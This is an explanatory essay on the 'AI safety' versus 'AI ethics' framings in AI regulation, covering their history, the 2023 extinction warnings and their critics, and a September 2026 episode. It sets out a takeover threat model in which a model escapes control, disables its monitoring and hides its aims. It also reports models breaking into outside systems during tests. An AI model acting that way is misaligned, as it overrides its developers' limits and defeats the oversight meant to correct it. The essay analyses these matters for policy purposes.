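# "AI safety" and "AI ethics" as rival framings in AI regulation

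## What "safety" and "ethics" mean in AI regulation

"AI safety" and "AI ethics" are names for two views of what the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) should deal with first. The ethics view gives priority to harms such as algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful or unfair differences in how an automated system treats people of different groups. An outside auditor might check for this by comparing how often an employer's program for ranking job applications passes men and women, or Black and white applicants, on to an interview. The safety view gives priority to preventing disasters that have not yet happened. To look for early signs of one, evaluators might give a newly trained model tasks inside a sealed computer system and watch whether it copies itself to an outside server, disables its monitoring or otherwise escapes its developer's control.

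A legislature can require both safety and ethics measures, and either can take the form of a third-party audit, a check by an assessor independent of the developer. Yet many people who work on these problems see the two as competing for lawmakers' attention. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) warned that the perception of two opposed camps could lead to "regulatory deadlocks".

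Under the AI safety framing, regulation should first prevent catastrophic failure or misuse of very capable AI. The worst such outcomes, human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, are called existential risks. Under the AI ethics framing, regulation should first address harms AI already does, usually called present harms, such as discrimination, misinformation, surveillance and decisions for which nobody is accountable. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician whose own work leans toward safety, calls the difference "mostly one of emphasis" in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024).

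Usage is looser than these definitions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives examples of prominent writers who treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. Some people in AI ethics also use "existential" for threats to a particular person or community. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, used it this way at a summit in Britain in 2023. She asked of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, "is that not existential for her?"

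A regulator who starts from safety focuses mainly on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws often define these models by the computing power used to train them or by the developer's revenue. The European Union's AI Act uses a related term, "systemic risk", for the large-scale risks of the most capable general-purpose models. The regulator wants to act before release, because acting after a catastrophe would be too late, and so relies on indirect evidence: tests of what a model can do, forecasts of what its successors will do, and arguments about how control might fail. The remedies range from requiring safeguards and incident reports to delaying or blocking a model.

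A regulator that starts from ethics has to deal with many more organizations than one that starts from safety, because it covers the employer, bank, police force or welfare office that uses a system as well as the company that built it. It focuses on the moment when the system affects someone, and its evidence can come from records of past decisions and from the people they affected. The remedies are notice, an explanation, a way to appeal, compensation and, for some uses, a ban.

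These are tendencies, but they match what researchers in the two fields write about. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of recourse against automated decisions came up almost only in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks came up almost only in the safety papers. On governance, the ethics papers mostly dealt with liability and accountability, while the safety papers mostly dealt with technical robustness and reliability.

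The word "safety" can also refer to either framing. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compared the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. Under the Blueprint, a system is safe if its risks, including discrimination, stay within an acceptable threshold in normal operation. SB 1047 covered a few models and addressed incidents that cause mass casualties or very large financial damage. Wang pointed out that a model could satisfy the bill but fail the Blueprint's standard, or follow the Blueprint and still cause a catastrophe.

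### How the words got these meanings

The fields of AI safety and AI ethics took formal shape from the mid-2010s, as AI systems came into practical use, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Wang traces the older fear of losing control of machines to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more efficient. The fear's modern form owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

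Bostrom's argument, in Häggström's summary, has two main premises. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent machine need not care about people. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping one's goals unchanged, serve nearly every final goal. If both hold, a machine far more capable than people, with goals even slightly different from theirs, would resist correction and compete with them for resources, even without malice. It would also have reason to hide its aims until it was strong enough to win. This is the reason for the sealed test environment and the interest in whether a model evades its monitoring. Häggström grants that the framework is not a mathematical theorem, but thinks it has withstood a decade of scrutiny.

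*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an undated blog post by a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, describes the adoption of the term "AI safety" around 2015 as an effort to make work on existential risk respectable by grouping it with problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. The post's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper by scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It dealt with accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behavior that emerges when designers specify the wrong objective or make mistakes in training. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), which announced the paper for Google, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". *Concrete Problems* expressed strong support for work on fairness and privacy, but it already set accidents apart as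 "another class of problem".

Funders favored work on the more extreme risks. Much of the money came from effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with the resources available, and from people drawn to its offshoot longtermism, which gives great weight to the interests of future generations. In a column for the British magazine Prospect, a critic explains the argument that if the future may hold countless people, even a small chance that AI destroys them makes prevention as urgent as fighting climate change. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, said in 2016 that, other things being equal, it was more interested in developments "that would affect more people and more deeply".

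It is hard to say how far existential risk defined AI safety by 2020, because the people who worried about it often wrote about it informally. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) opens by observing that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the subject explicitly at length. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) presented extinction as the field's distinctive risk scenario.

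AI ethics developed around different institutions from AI safety. Its two main conferences, AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency), both began in 2018. Researchers such as Safiya Umoja Noble, Joy Buolamwini and Cathy O'Neil had been drawing attention to inequities in software that judged people, and the field settled on principles that included fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability.

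Its best-known paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), asked whether language models, which learn to predict text, could be too big. Companies were already building these models. The paper cited an earlier estimate that training and tuning a single model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. It argued that text scraped from the web overrepresents white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views, and that a model trained on this text can amplify them. It also argued that if a dataset is too large to document, nobody can say what is in it. It recommended weighing environmental impact and financial cost first, and collecting only as much data as researchers could document.

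Timnit Gebru, one of the paper's lead authors, co-led Google's AI ethics team and left the company in December 2020 in a dispute over the draft. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, takes Gebru's side and calls the dismissal a "signal moment". The episode gave people in AI ethics a reason to distrust companies that promised to police themselves, and it made a dispute over present harms central to the field's public history.

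In November 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI, told an audience that he had until recently thought "AI safety" and "AI ethics" were nearly synonymous, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". The open letters of 2023 brought newspaper coverage of the dispute.

The broad sense of "safety" remained in use. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* reported that the US AI Safety Institute started with a mandate ranging from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared the term to "election integrity", which everyone supports but each speaker defines differently. Some researchers want to restore the broad sense. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) objects that the focus on existential risk has overshadowed decades of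 engineering work on reliable systems, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and the rest. Bristow and colleagues criticize both labels. They argue that if "safety" refers only to extinction, biased policing software is not a safety matter even for the people it endangers. They also find "ethics" an odd name for one side of the dispute, since longtermism, on the other side, is itself a position in moral philosophy.

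### Why "near-term" and "long-term" describe the split badly

The older labels "near-term" and "long-term" have caused even more confusion. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found that researchers using them conflated four questions, each a matter of degree. *Capabilities* concerns whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones. *Impacts* concerns whether to look at immediate effects on society or those much further in the future. *Certainty* concerns whether to work on problems that people understand fairly well or on speculative ones. *Extremity* concerns whether to give priority to the largest possible effects.

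| Dimension | Hiring software that discriminates | A model that escapes its developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current systems | More advanced systems, though experts dispute how much more |
| Impacts | Immediate for a rejected applicant; decades long if the software entrenches inequality | Possibly within a few years; permanent in the worst case |
| Certainty | High for individual applicants, much lower for society over decades | Low |
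| Extremity | Limited for each person, large across a labor market | As large as any harm can be |

The labels fit the first row but are less accurate after that. Discriminatory software is a "near-term" problem, but its effects may last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers were neglecting such long-run consequences of current systems, and gave the example of present-day injustices that could become irreversible. A lawmaker who classifies hiring algorithms as "near-term" is likely to overlook these consequences too.

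"Long-term" is also a poor label for loss of control. Häggström points out that the most respected forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years. An event expected that soon is not long-term in any ordinary sense. According to Bristow and colleagues, "near-term" can also be insulting because it suggests that people who care about discrimination are short-sighted, while "long-term" is flattering to those who adopt it.

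This kind of confusion has derailed actual arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Bostrom with a survey showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence being close. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and tractable now. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that the divide came mainly from the tension between prioritizing extreme problems and prioritizing certain ones, which seems right. That tension also explains why better forecasts alone will not close the divide.

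### Transparency, which both sides claim

The demands of the two framings overlap, most plainly on transparency, so the framings are not opposites. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) pairs "transparency" in ethics with "interpretability" in safety as two approaches to the same problem of opacity.

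Ethics and safety researchers want transparency for different purposes. Ethics researchers want explanations that people can act on when a machine rejects their loan applications, and records that show whose work or whose abuse went into the training data. Safety researchers want to see inside a model to monitor and control it, and they study training data to learn what the model can do and what it has memorized. A transparency law can therefore serve one purpose and do little for the other. Requiring developers to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests does not help the loan applicant, and a government would learn little from a right to an explanation about whether a model could help build a weapon.

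People can still agree on a concrete measure when their reasons for supporting it differ. Political theorists call this an incompletely theorized agreement. Transparency is an obvious candidate, provided the law requires the disclosures each side needs.

### What the two sides disagree about

The deepest disagreement is factual and, according to Bristow and colleagues, concerns how likely people are to build autonomous systems they cannot control. Most people on the safety side think this will eventually be possible if the technology keeps developing. Those on the ethics side tend to think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future, if such systems are possible at all. Other disputes follow from this one, including how urgent the matter is and which rules are proportionate. For example, if loss of control is unrealistic, a power to block new models looks like a heavy burden with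 no benefit.

The two camps also have different moral priorities, and these would differ even if everyone agreed on how likely a catastrophe is. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, meaning that it aims for the greatest total benefit and counts everyone's interests, including those of future people. The ethics agenda gives special weight to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. This leads to the distraction argument, which holds that focusing on extinction takes attention, money or political will away from present harms. Safety advocates complain in turn that fixing today's algorithms is pointless if a coming catastrophe is ignored.

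The two fields also differ over what counts as evidence. Safety researchers often reason from probabilities and from how a system might behave in conditions that do not yet exist, while ethics researchers reason from documented injuries and the social structures that produce them. The AI researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The obvious reply is that some disasters would leave no survivors to document them. Still, the fields share some concerns about evidence. Among the few papers that engage in some depth with the other field's concerns, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that about three quarters from each side dealt with the evidence behind safety claims, and researchers on both sides doubted that standard tests measure what they are supposed to.

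Suspicion about motives makes the dispute worse. Critics on the ethics side argue that talk of extinction benefits AI companies because it advertises the power of their products, draws attention away from copyright and surveillance, and may lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow. They fear regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to serve themselves. Bristow and colleagues accept that the extinction narrative has corporate value. That value is a reason to read a company's proposals carefully, but it does not settle whether the risk is real.

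### Who fits neither camp

Bristow and colleagues think the two-camp picture is a caricature. People combine views in ways that fit neither camp, for instance on whether recent progress is genuine, whether AI companies have too much power, and whether developers should publish their models for anyone to use. People on both the political left and right worry about uncontrollable AI. Open-source developers, security professionals, regulators and people outside rich countries have their own priorities.

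There is some support for this in the research literature, where open hostility is rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had an AI model sort 3,536 papers from AI safety and AI ethics by how they dealt with the other field, and checked 272 of the results by hand. About 95 percent of the papers did not engage with the other field in any depth. Only 32 tried to discredit it, and most of those came from AI ethics. However, academic papers are a poor guide to lobbying or social media, and the comparison presupposes the division into two fields. Even false stereotypes can also have effects if people use them to choose allies. Bristow and colleagues considered the topic so sensitive that they withheld part of their reference list and the names of everyone who had commented on the draft.

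Outside both camps, the most important people for legislation are those who want less regulation altogether. Häggström calls them accelerationists and includes the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They fear that excessive caution will delay the benefits of AI. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Andreessen condemned "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" in a single list, which suggests that the difference between safety and ethics hardly matters to accelerationists.

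Any two of the three groups can form an alliance. Häggström considers ethics and safety natural partners against the accelerationists. But in a public debate in June 2023, LeCun and the researcher Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, argued together that AI posed no existential threat. Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, pairs safety advocates with accelerationists because both groups come from the same futurist movements and many in both hope to see superintelligence built. Häggström rejects this conclusion but concedes that the heads of the leading laboratories endorse safety in public while racing to build more capable models.

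Arguments about national security don't belong only to the safety side or the ethics side. The essay on Schneier's site calls the people who make them "warriors". They talk about terrorists with new weapons or an arms race with China, some out of real concern and some for profit, and their arguments can be used either to restrict AI or to free it from oversight.

The quarrel between safety and ethics advocates is only one possible reason a bill fails. Industry lobbying, a governor's veto or a party's other priorities may be enough, and in the United States a federal law can also override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. Testing the claim that the split blocks legislation requires asking, for each law or bill, whose concerns it addresses, who supported and opposed it, why it passed or failed, and whether safety and ethics advocates working together would plausibly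 have changed the result.

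## The extinction warnings of 2023 and 2026 and their critics

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. Two months later the heads of leading companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 similar warnings came from inside the companies, amid reports that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had broken into systems outside their tests. Each time, people concerned with present harms objected in much the same way, arguing that the warnings distract from those harms, advertise the product and help companies shape the rules.

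### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter, proposed a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. By early May, the letter had 27,565 signatures.

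The pause letter is less about extinction than its reputation suggests, and it never uses the word. It based its case for a pause on four questions: whether to let machines flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth"; whether to automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"; whether to develop nonhuman minds that might replace people; and whether to risk losing control of civilization. Its footnotes cited *Stochastic Parrots* as well as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Stuart Russell and Häggström signed, as one would expect, but so did the director of Harvard's center for ethics and the president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

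On March 31, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

| Matter | Future of Life Institute | Gebru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models | A pause of at least six months, with a government moratorium if companies do not act | No pause requested; regulation should shape what companies choose to build |
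| Synthetic media | Systems for watermarking and for tracing where media come from | People should always know when they are encountering it |
| Disclosure | Government tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | Companies must document and disclose training data and model architectures |
| Outside checks | Shared safety protocols under independent audit, a certification system and new regulators | No auditor or new regulator requested |
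| Responsibility for harm | Liability for harm that AI causes | Builders accountable for what their products put out |
| Work | Institutions to cope with economic disruption | An end to exploitative labor practices |
| Research | Public funding for technical safety research | No request |
| Who decides | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Not tech leaders, nor academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money; the people AI affects most should have a say |

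The letter and the reply by Gebru and colleagues overlap considerably, since both ask for ways to identify synthetic media and for companies to answer for the damage their systems do. Gebru and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms", which they listed as the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The criticism is fair on workers and data, which the letter does not discuss, but wrong on synthetic media, since the letter raised the risk of propaganda and proposed watermarking. On the concentration of power, the letter objected to tech leaders making society's decisions but proposed only to supervise them.

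Gebru and colleagues disagreed more deeply with the letter's language, which described AI systems as "powerful digital minds". They answered that such phrases lead people to imagine a sentient being behind the text, trust what it produces, and hold the machine responsible for what a company did. They also connected the letter to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..." Reuters also noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

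Mitchell also made the more practical complaint that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". This is a serious defect in a proposed moratorium, because a regulator can't enforce a limit without a way to measure it. Later laws on frontier models addressed this by setting numerical thresholds.

The critics had their own reasons to want slower growth in model size. In 2021 they had asked whether language models could be too big, and in their 2023 reply they denied that the race toward larger ones was inevitable. The two groups could have supported a slowdown for different reasons, as people do in an incompletely theorized agreement. The Future of Life Institute (2023) allowed for this, writing in answers to questions about the letter that signatories did not have to agree with all of it. But Gebru and colleagues thought the letter's reasons were harmful, so signing would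 have meant spreading them.

Their support would probably not have changed the result. No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Thousands of people had already signed the letter, including some of the most eminent computer scientists, but it had no means of making competing companies stop, and there was no bill for a wider coalition to support.

### The one-sentence statement

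The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk on May 30, 2023. Its signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other risks on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi 2023). More than 350 researchers, executives and others signed. Among them were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI (Goudarzi 2023).

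The AI researcher David Krueger had proposed a one-sentence text because more people could agree to it than to a long letter. But the sentence contained no demands, so a chief executive could sign the Statement without changing anything the company did. Altman and Hassabis signed it, and neither is among the prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute listed for the pause letter.

The Statement's sentence also left out propaganda and job loss. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, said at the time that bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and weapons were also urgent risks. But the sentence was short, and few people read his comments alongside it. The Statement suited the critics' case much better than the pause letter had, because company heads were among its signatories and it didn't mention present harms.

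### The distraction argument

Critics have made the distraction argument in many forms. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Lawmakers, journalists and the public can attend to only a few AI problems at a time.
2. Talk of extinction uses up attention that would otherwise go to present harms.
3. Present harms are happening, while extinction is conjecture.
4. Therefore the warnings delay help for people whom AI is already harming, and achieve little in return.

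A hearing or bill whose focus shifted from present harms to extinction and did not shift back would be good evidence for this. The journalist Karen Hao described such a hearing to Democracy Now! (2025). She said that when Altman testified before the US Senate during the Biden administration, senators asked about jobs, copyright and the environment. By her account, Altman answered that the thing to worry about was rogue AI systems escaping from data centers, and the senators turned from current regulation to future regulation.

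This is one critic's paraphrase of one hearing. It suggests that a skilled witness can change the subject by bringing up extinction, but the argument depends on the Senate otherwise having passed a law on copyright or jobs, and the paraphrase doesn't show that it would have.

The usual reply is that attention is not fixed. Hendrycks said that societies can manage several risks at once and that the choice was "yes/and" rather than "either/or". Someone who starts reading about AI because of extinction may go on to read about hiring software. Events since 2023 give this reply some support, because a movement against a present harm grew large after the extinction warnings became famous. Hao herself later told Democracy Now! that local protests had stalled more than $100 billion worth of data centers in 2025, with support from across the political spectrum.

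A similar case comes from September 2026, when the warnings dominated technology policy in the United States. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists bills that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed that month, including seven on the energy and water use of data centers, 13 on children's safety online, and one that forbids employers to leave firing decisions to AI alone. The alarm did not stop these bills, but they are weak evidence about where attention goes, because California's legislators had written them before it began.

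The claim that concern about extinction displaces concern about other harms is the weakest step in the critics' argument. It is also the easiest to check, and researchers have since tested it experimentally.

### The hype argument

The hype argument concerns what the warnings do for the companies that issue them:

1. AI companies need investors and customers to believe that their systems are, or soon will be, extremely powerful.
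2. Anyone who warns that a system could kill everyone implies that it is extremely powerful.
3. Therefore the warnings promote the product, and listeners should discount them when they come from people who profit from it.

Someone can think the warnings promote the product and still not think listeners should discount them. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, takes roughly this position in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that the risks may be real and that the warnings may still work as advertising, "intentional or not". Buyers who believe that a technology could end civilization will also believe that it can do routine tasks such as handling email.

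The claim that the warnings promote AI would be stronger if investment rose after they appeared. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026), a critic of the warnings, noted that AI stocks had instead fallen in September 2026 in the days since the latest ones. A few days of share prices prove little, but Lennard responded to the fall by arguing that investment in AI and investment in AI safety are likely to enrich the same people.

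Serazio also studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Companies therefore seem to sell convenience in their advertising. Warnings of doom may still impress investors, who are buying a share of the future rather than a tool to use.

The case for discounting the warnings depends on a difference between people who profit from AI and people who don't. The evidence mostly goes against the critics. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Many signatories of both texts were professors with no product to sell. The researcher whose resignation set off the 2026 debate gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). These people could all be mistaken, and they may have absorbed assumptions common in the industry, but it is hard to explain their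 views by a wish to sell software.

A different version of the argument does not depend on anyone's motives. Gebru and colleagues argued in 2023 that inflated claims lead people to trust chatbots uncritically. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) likewise blamed overstatement for the use of systems that are not ready in medicine and war. One could object that a warning about an uncontrollable machine should make people less willing to trust it with a patient, but people may well remember that experts called the machine powerful and forget that they also called it unsafe. Measuring users' trust before and after they read such warnings would help settle the matter.

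### The capture argument

Regulatory capture is the most important of the three arguments for legislation, because it predicts what the resulting rules will look like:

1. Companies that face regulation want rules they can shape.
2. If the danger lies in future systems that few outsiders understand, lawmakers will rely on the companies to describe it and to suggest remedies.
3. Therefore extinction warnings tend to produce rules that suit the companies and leave their current products alone.

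Comparing what companies say about extinction with what they lobby for could support this. The main evidence is again Hao's account of Altman. According to Hao, Altman welcomed regulation under Biden but directed it at models that did not yet exist. Under Trump, he asked for a "light-touch approach", citing competition with China and the burden of 50 different sets of state rules. If the account is right, OpenAI changed its argument but kept the same aim, which is consistent with a company trying to limit the rules on its present business. But it also means that OpenAI could pursue that aim without mentioning extinction.

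Gebru renewed the charge on October 1, 2026, two days after the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI with President Trump. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that the companies were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody could hold them "liable through existing laws". The accord is at least consistent with this, since the companies had warned of a grave danger and the government had responded with commitments it could not enforce.

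Critics use "capture" for two opposite outcomes. Some fear strict rules that only large companies can afford, while Gebru complained in 2026 about rules so weak that they bind nobody. If both count as capture, no law could be evidence against the argument. To make it testable, critics would have to commit to a prediction beforehand, for instance that companies which warn of extinction will fight liability and any outside power to block a model.

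By that test, the pause letter looks like a poor instrument of regulatory capture, since its signatories asked for liability, new regulators and, if necessary, a government moratorium. The capture argument fits the Statement better because the Statement proposed no policy and left that to others. The argument should therefore be applied to each proposal separately, as a mention of extinction in a preamble is weak evidence for or against capture.

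### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, the Associated Press reported (Huamani, 2026). He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous body of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and a self-improving system would help to build its own successors.

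Coxon added that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030, and that this was not a marketing stunt. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) pointed out that none of this was new. The reaction inside the company, however, had changed. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that important current Anthropic employees publicly endorsed the view that AI companies might be racing toward catastrophe. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 percent, which Hinton told the BBC was "not unreasonable". Such a figure is a personal judgment, since there are no past cases from which to calculate it.

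Coxon asked for much less than the pause letter had. He mainly urged other researchers at the companies to "call for different conditions", which the commentary in Fortune criticized as vague. Others used the occasion to tell the public to phone their legislators.

The day after Coxon's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached real systems belonging to outsiders during a cybersecurity test, the fourth such incident the company had made public. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed further incidents through the month in which their models had broken into or probed outside systems without authorization. OpenAI's models had reached websites of the US and Australian governments. On September 29 the New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had warned their executives that model tests were poorly supervised, and that the executives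 had set the warnings aside to avoid delaying releases.

Krueger, who had proposed the one-sentence Statement in 2023, thought such failures were predictable. In August, after earlier reports of models breaking into other systems, he said in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026) that such incidents were "what we should expect", because developers understand little about their models and have only primitive methods of controlling them. He called for regulation and a moratorium.

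Within a week of Coxon's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He also promised outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems from within the company. Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment. Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, and Hassabis endorsed the essay but made no commitments of their own. On September 25 OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

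OpenAI's 2026 pause came closer to what the 2023 letter had requested than anything the companies did in response to that letter, but it still fell short. The letter had called for a pause that covered all the key companies, that outsiders could verify, and that governments would impose if necessary. In 2026, one company stopped training voluntarily. Outside evaluators might provide some of the verification if they have good enough access.

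The companies also faced a legal obstacle that the letter had not discussed. Four subscribers to AI services brought a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. A moratorium imposed by law would largely avoid that problem, since the companies would be following a rule rather than making an agreement with competitors.

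### How the critics answered in 2026

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and emeritus professor at New York University, had signed the pause letter in 2023. Two days after Coxon's announcement, Marcus told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) not to worry about extinction by 2030. Marcus thought some of what Coxon said was true, some was speculative and some lay outside Coxon's expertise. Coxon was a good witness to what people at the two companies believe, but that does not show whether they are right.

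Marcus also defended Coxon against people who had spread falsehoods about his career or called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. But he thought the constant focus on the end of the world had made it harder to deal with existing harms and risks. A person can evidently want a pause in AI training and still think talk of extinction does damage, a position that doesn't fit the division into two camps.

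In Lennard's version of the distraction argument, the warnings gave the executives a convenient way to avoid talking about known harms, whether or not they were sincere. Lennard found the timing suspicious, because the warnings came just as opposition to data centers was growing across party lines and campaigns were under way to ban AI in classrooms. But the same month brought a resignation and a series of embarrassing disclosures, which explain the warnings at least as well as a plan to change the subject does.

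In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argued that the industry had trained the public to believe that only the makers of AI can judge it. On this view, people should ask why anyone treats Hubinger as an authority before arguing over whether the figure should be his 10 percent or 1 percent. Ball quoted Emily Bender, who had lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

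Ball is right that building a system does not make someone an expert on the future of civilization, though journalists had often treated Coxon and Hubinger as if it did. But his objection does not address how likely extinction is. A one-in-ten chance of extinction would matter a great deal, whoever had first raised it. The break-ins also gave outsiders something to study besides insiders' beliefs, although most of what the public knew about the break-ins came from the companies themselves.

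On November 5, 2026, Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that the new warnings were "the same old, same old" with more money, and compared them with open letters from 2015 and 2023. Gebru recalled asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change was the real existential risk. Musk answered that climate change would not kill everyone, but AI could. Gebru interpreted such talk as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. Gebru thus goes further than the claim about hype, describing the warnings as a bid for power as well as a way to sell a product.

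Gebru added that OpenAI and Anthropic had been stepping up their warnings ahead of their first public share sales, and were now using the warnings as an excuse not to sell. That is possible, but under this theory the warnings would count as advertising if the companies sold shares and as a pretext if they didn't, so neither outcome is much evidence for it.

### What changed in three years

The present harms that critics emphasize changed somewhat between 2023 and 2026. In their 2023 reply, Gebru and colleagues wrote about exploited workers, stolen art, synthetic media and surveillance at borders. They did not mention energy or carbon emissions, although *Stochastic Parrots* had. By 2026 data centers were among critics' main concerns. In Democracy Now!'s *Hyperscale* (2026), the technology journalist Paris Marx described companies that had abandoned their climate targets and were building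 gas plants on site where they could not connect to the grid. Marx called the idea that AI might decide to wipe out humanity "a mix of science fiction and delusion" and an effective distraction from real harms. Lennard and Jacobin both also raised the military use of AI.

Data centers added to the ethics side's list of harms and also changed its politics. A data center has neighbors who can see it and attend a planning meeting, while a biased hiring program is hard to see and each rejected applicant experiences it alone. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has argued that few people understand how the industry's interests conflict with those of working people, partly because the best-known accounts of AI risk focus on technically defined bias or extinction. The institute wants to make AI a fight about power, a shift from the fairness research with which the ethics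 field began.

One risk predicted by the safety side had occurred by September 2026, when models had entered computers that their developers had never authorized them to enter. These incidents fall well short of what Altman described when he told senators about rogue systems leaving their data centers, which he conceded, in Hao's account, had not happened yet. A model that strays onto a government website during a test has not copied itself, evaded shutdown or taken control of anything, and the disclosures do not show that it had any aim beyond its assigned task. Leading developers could not, however, reliably keep their systems inside a test, and the larger safety argument depends on that premise.

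The same incidents also fit the ethics view. On October 1, Gebru complained that executives describe "faulty, unreliable systems" as all-knowing, and software that breaks into the wrong computer is certainly faulty. In 2023, Gebru and colleagues demanded that builders answer for what their products do, which would make the developer responsible for the break-in. Under the pause letter's audited protocols, someone independent would have had to check the test before it began. A legislator could adopt both measures without deciding whether the model was dangerous or merely defective.

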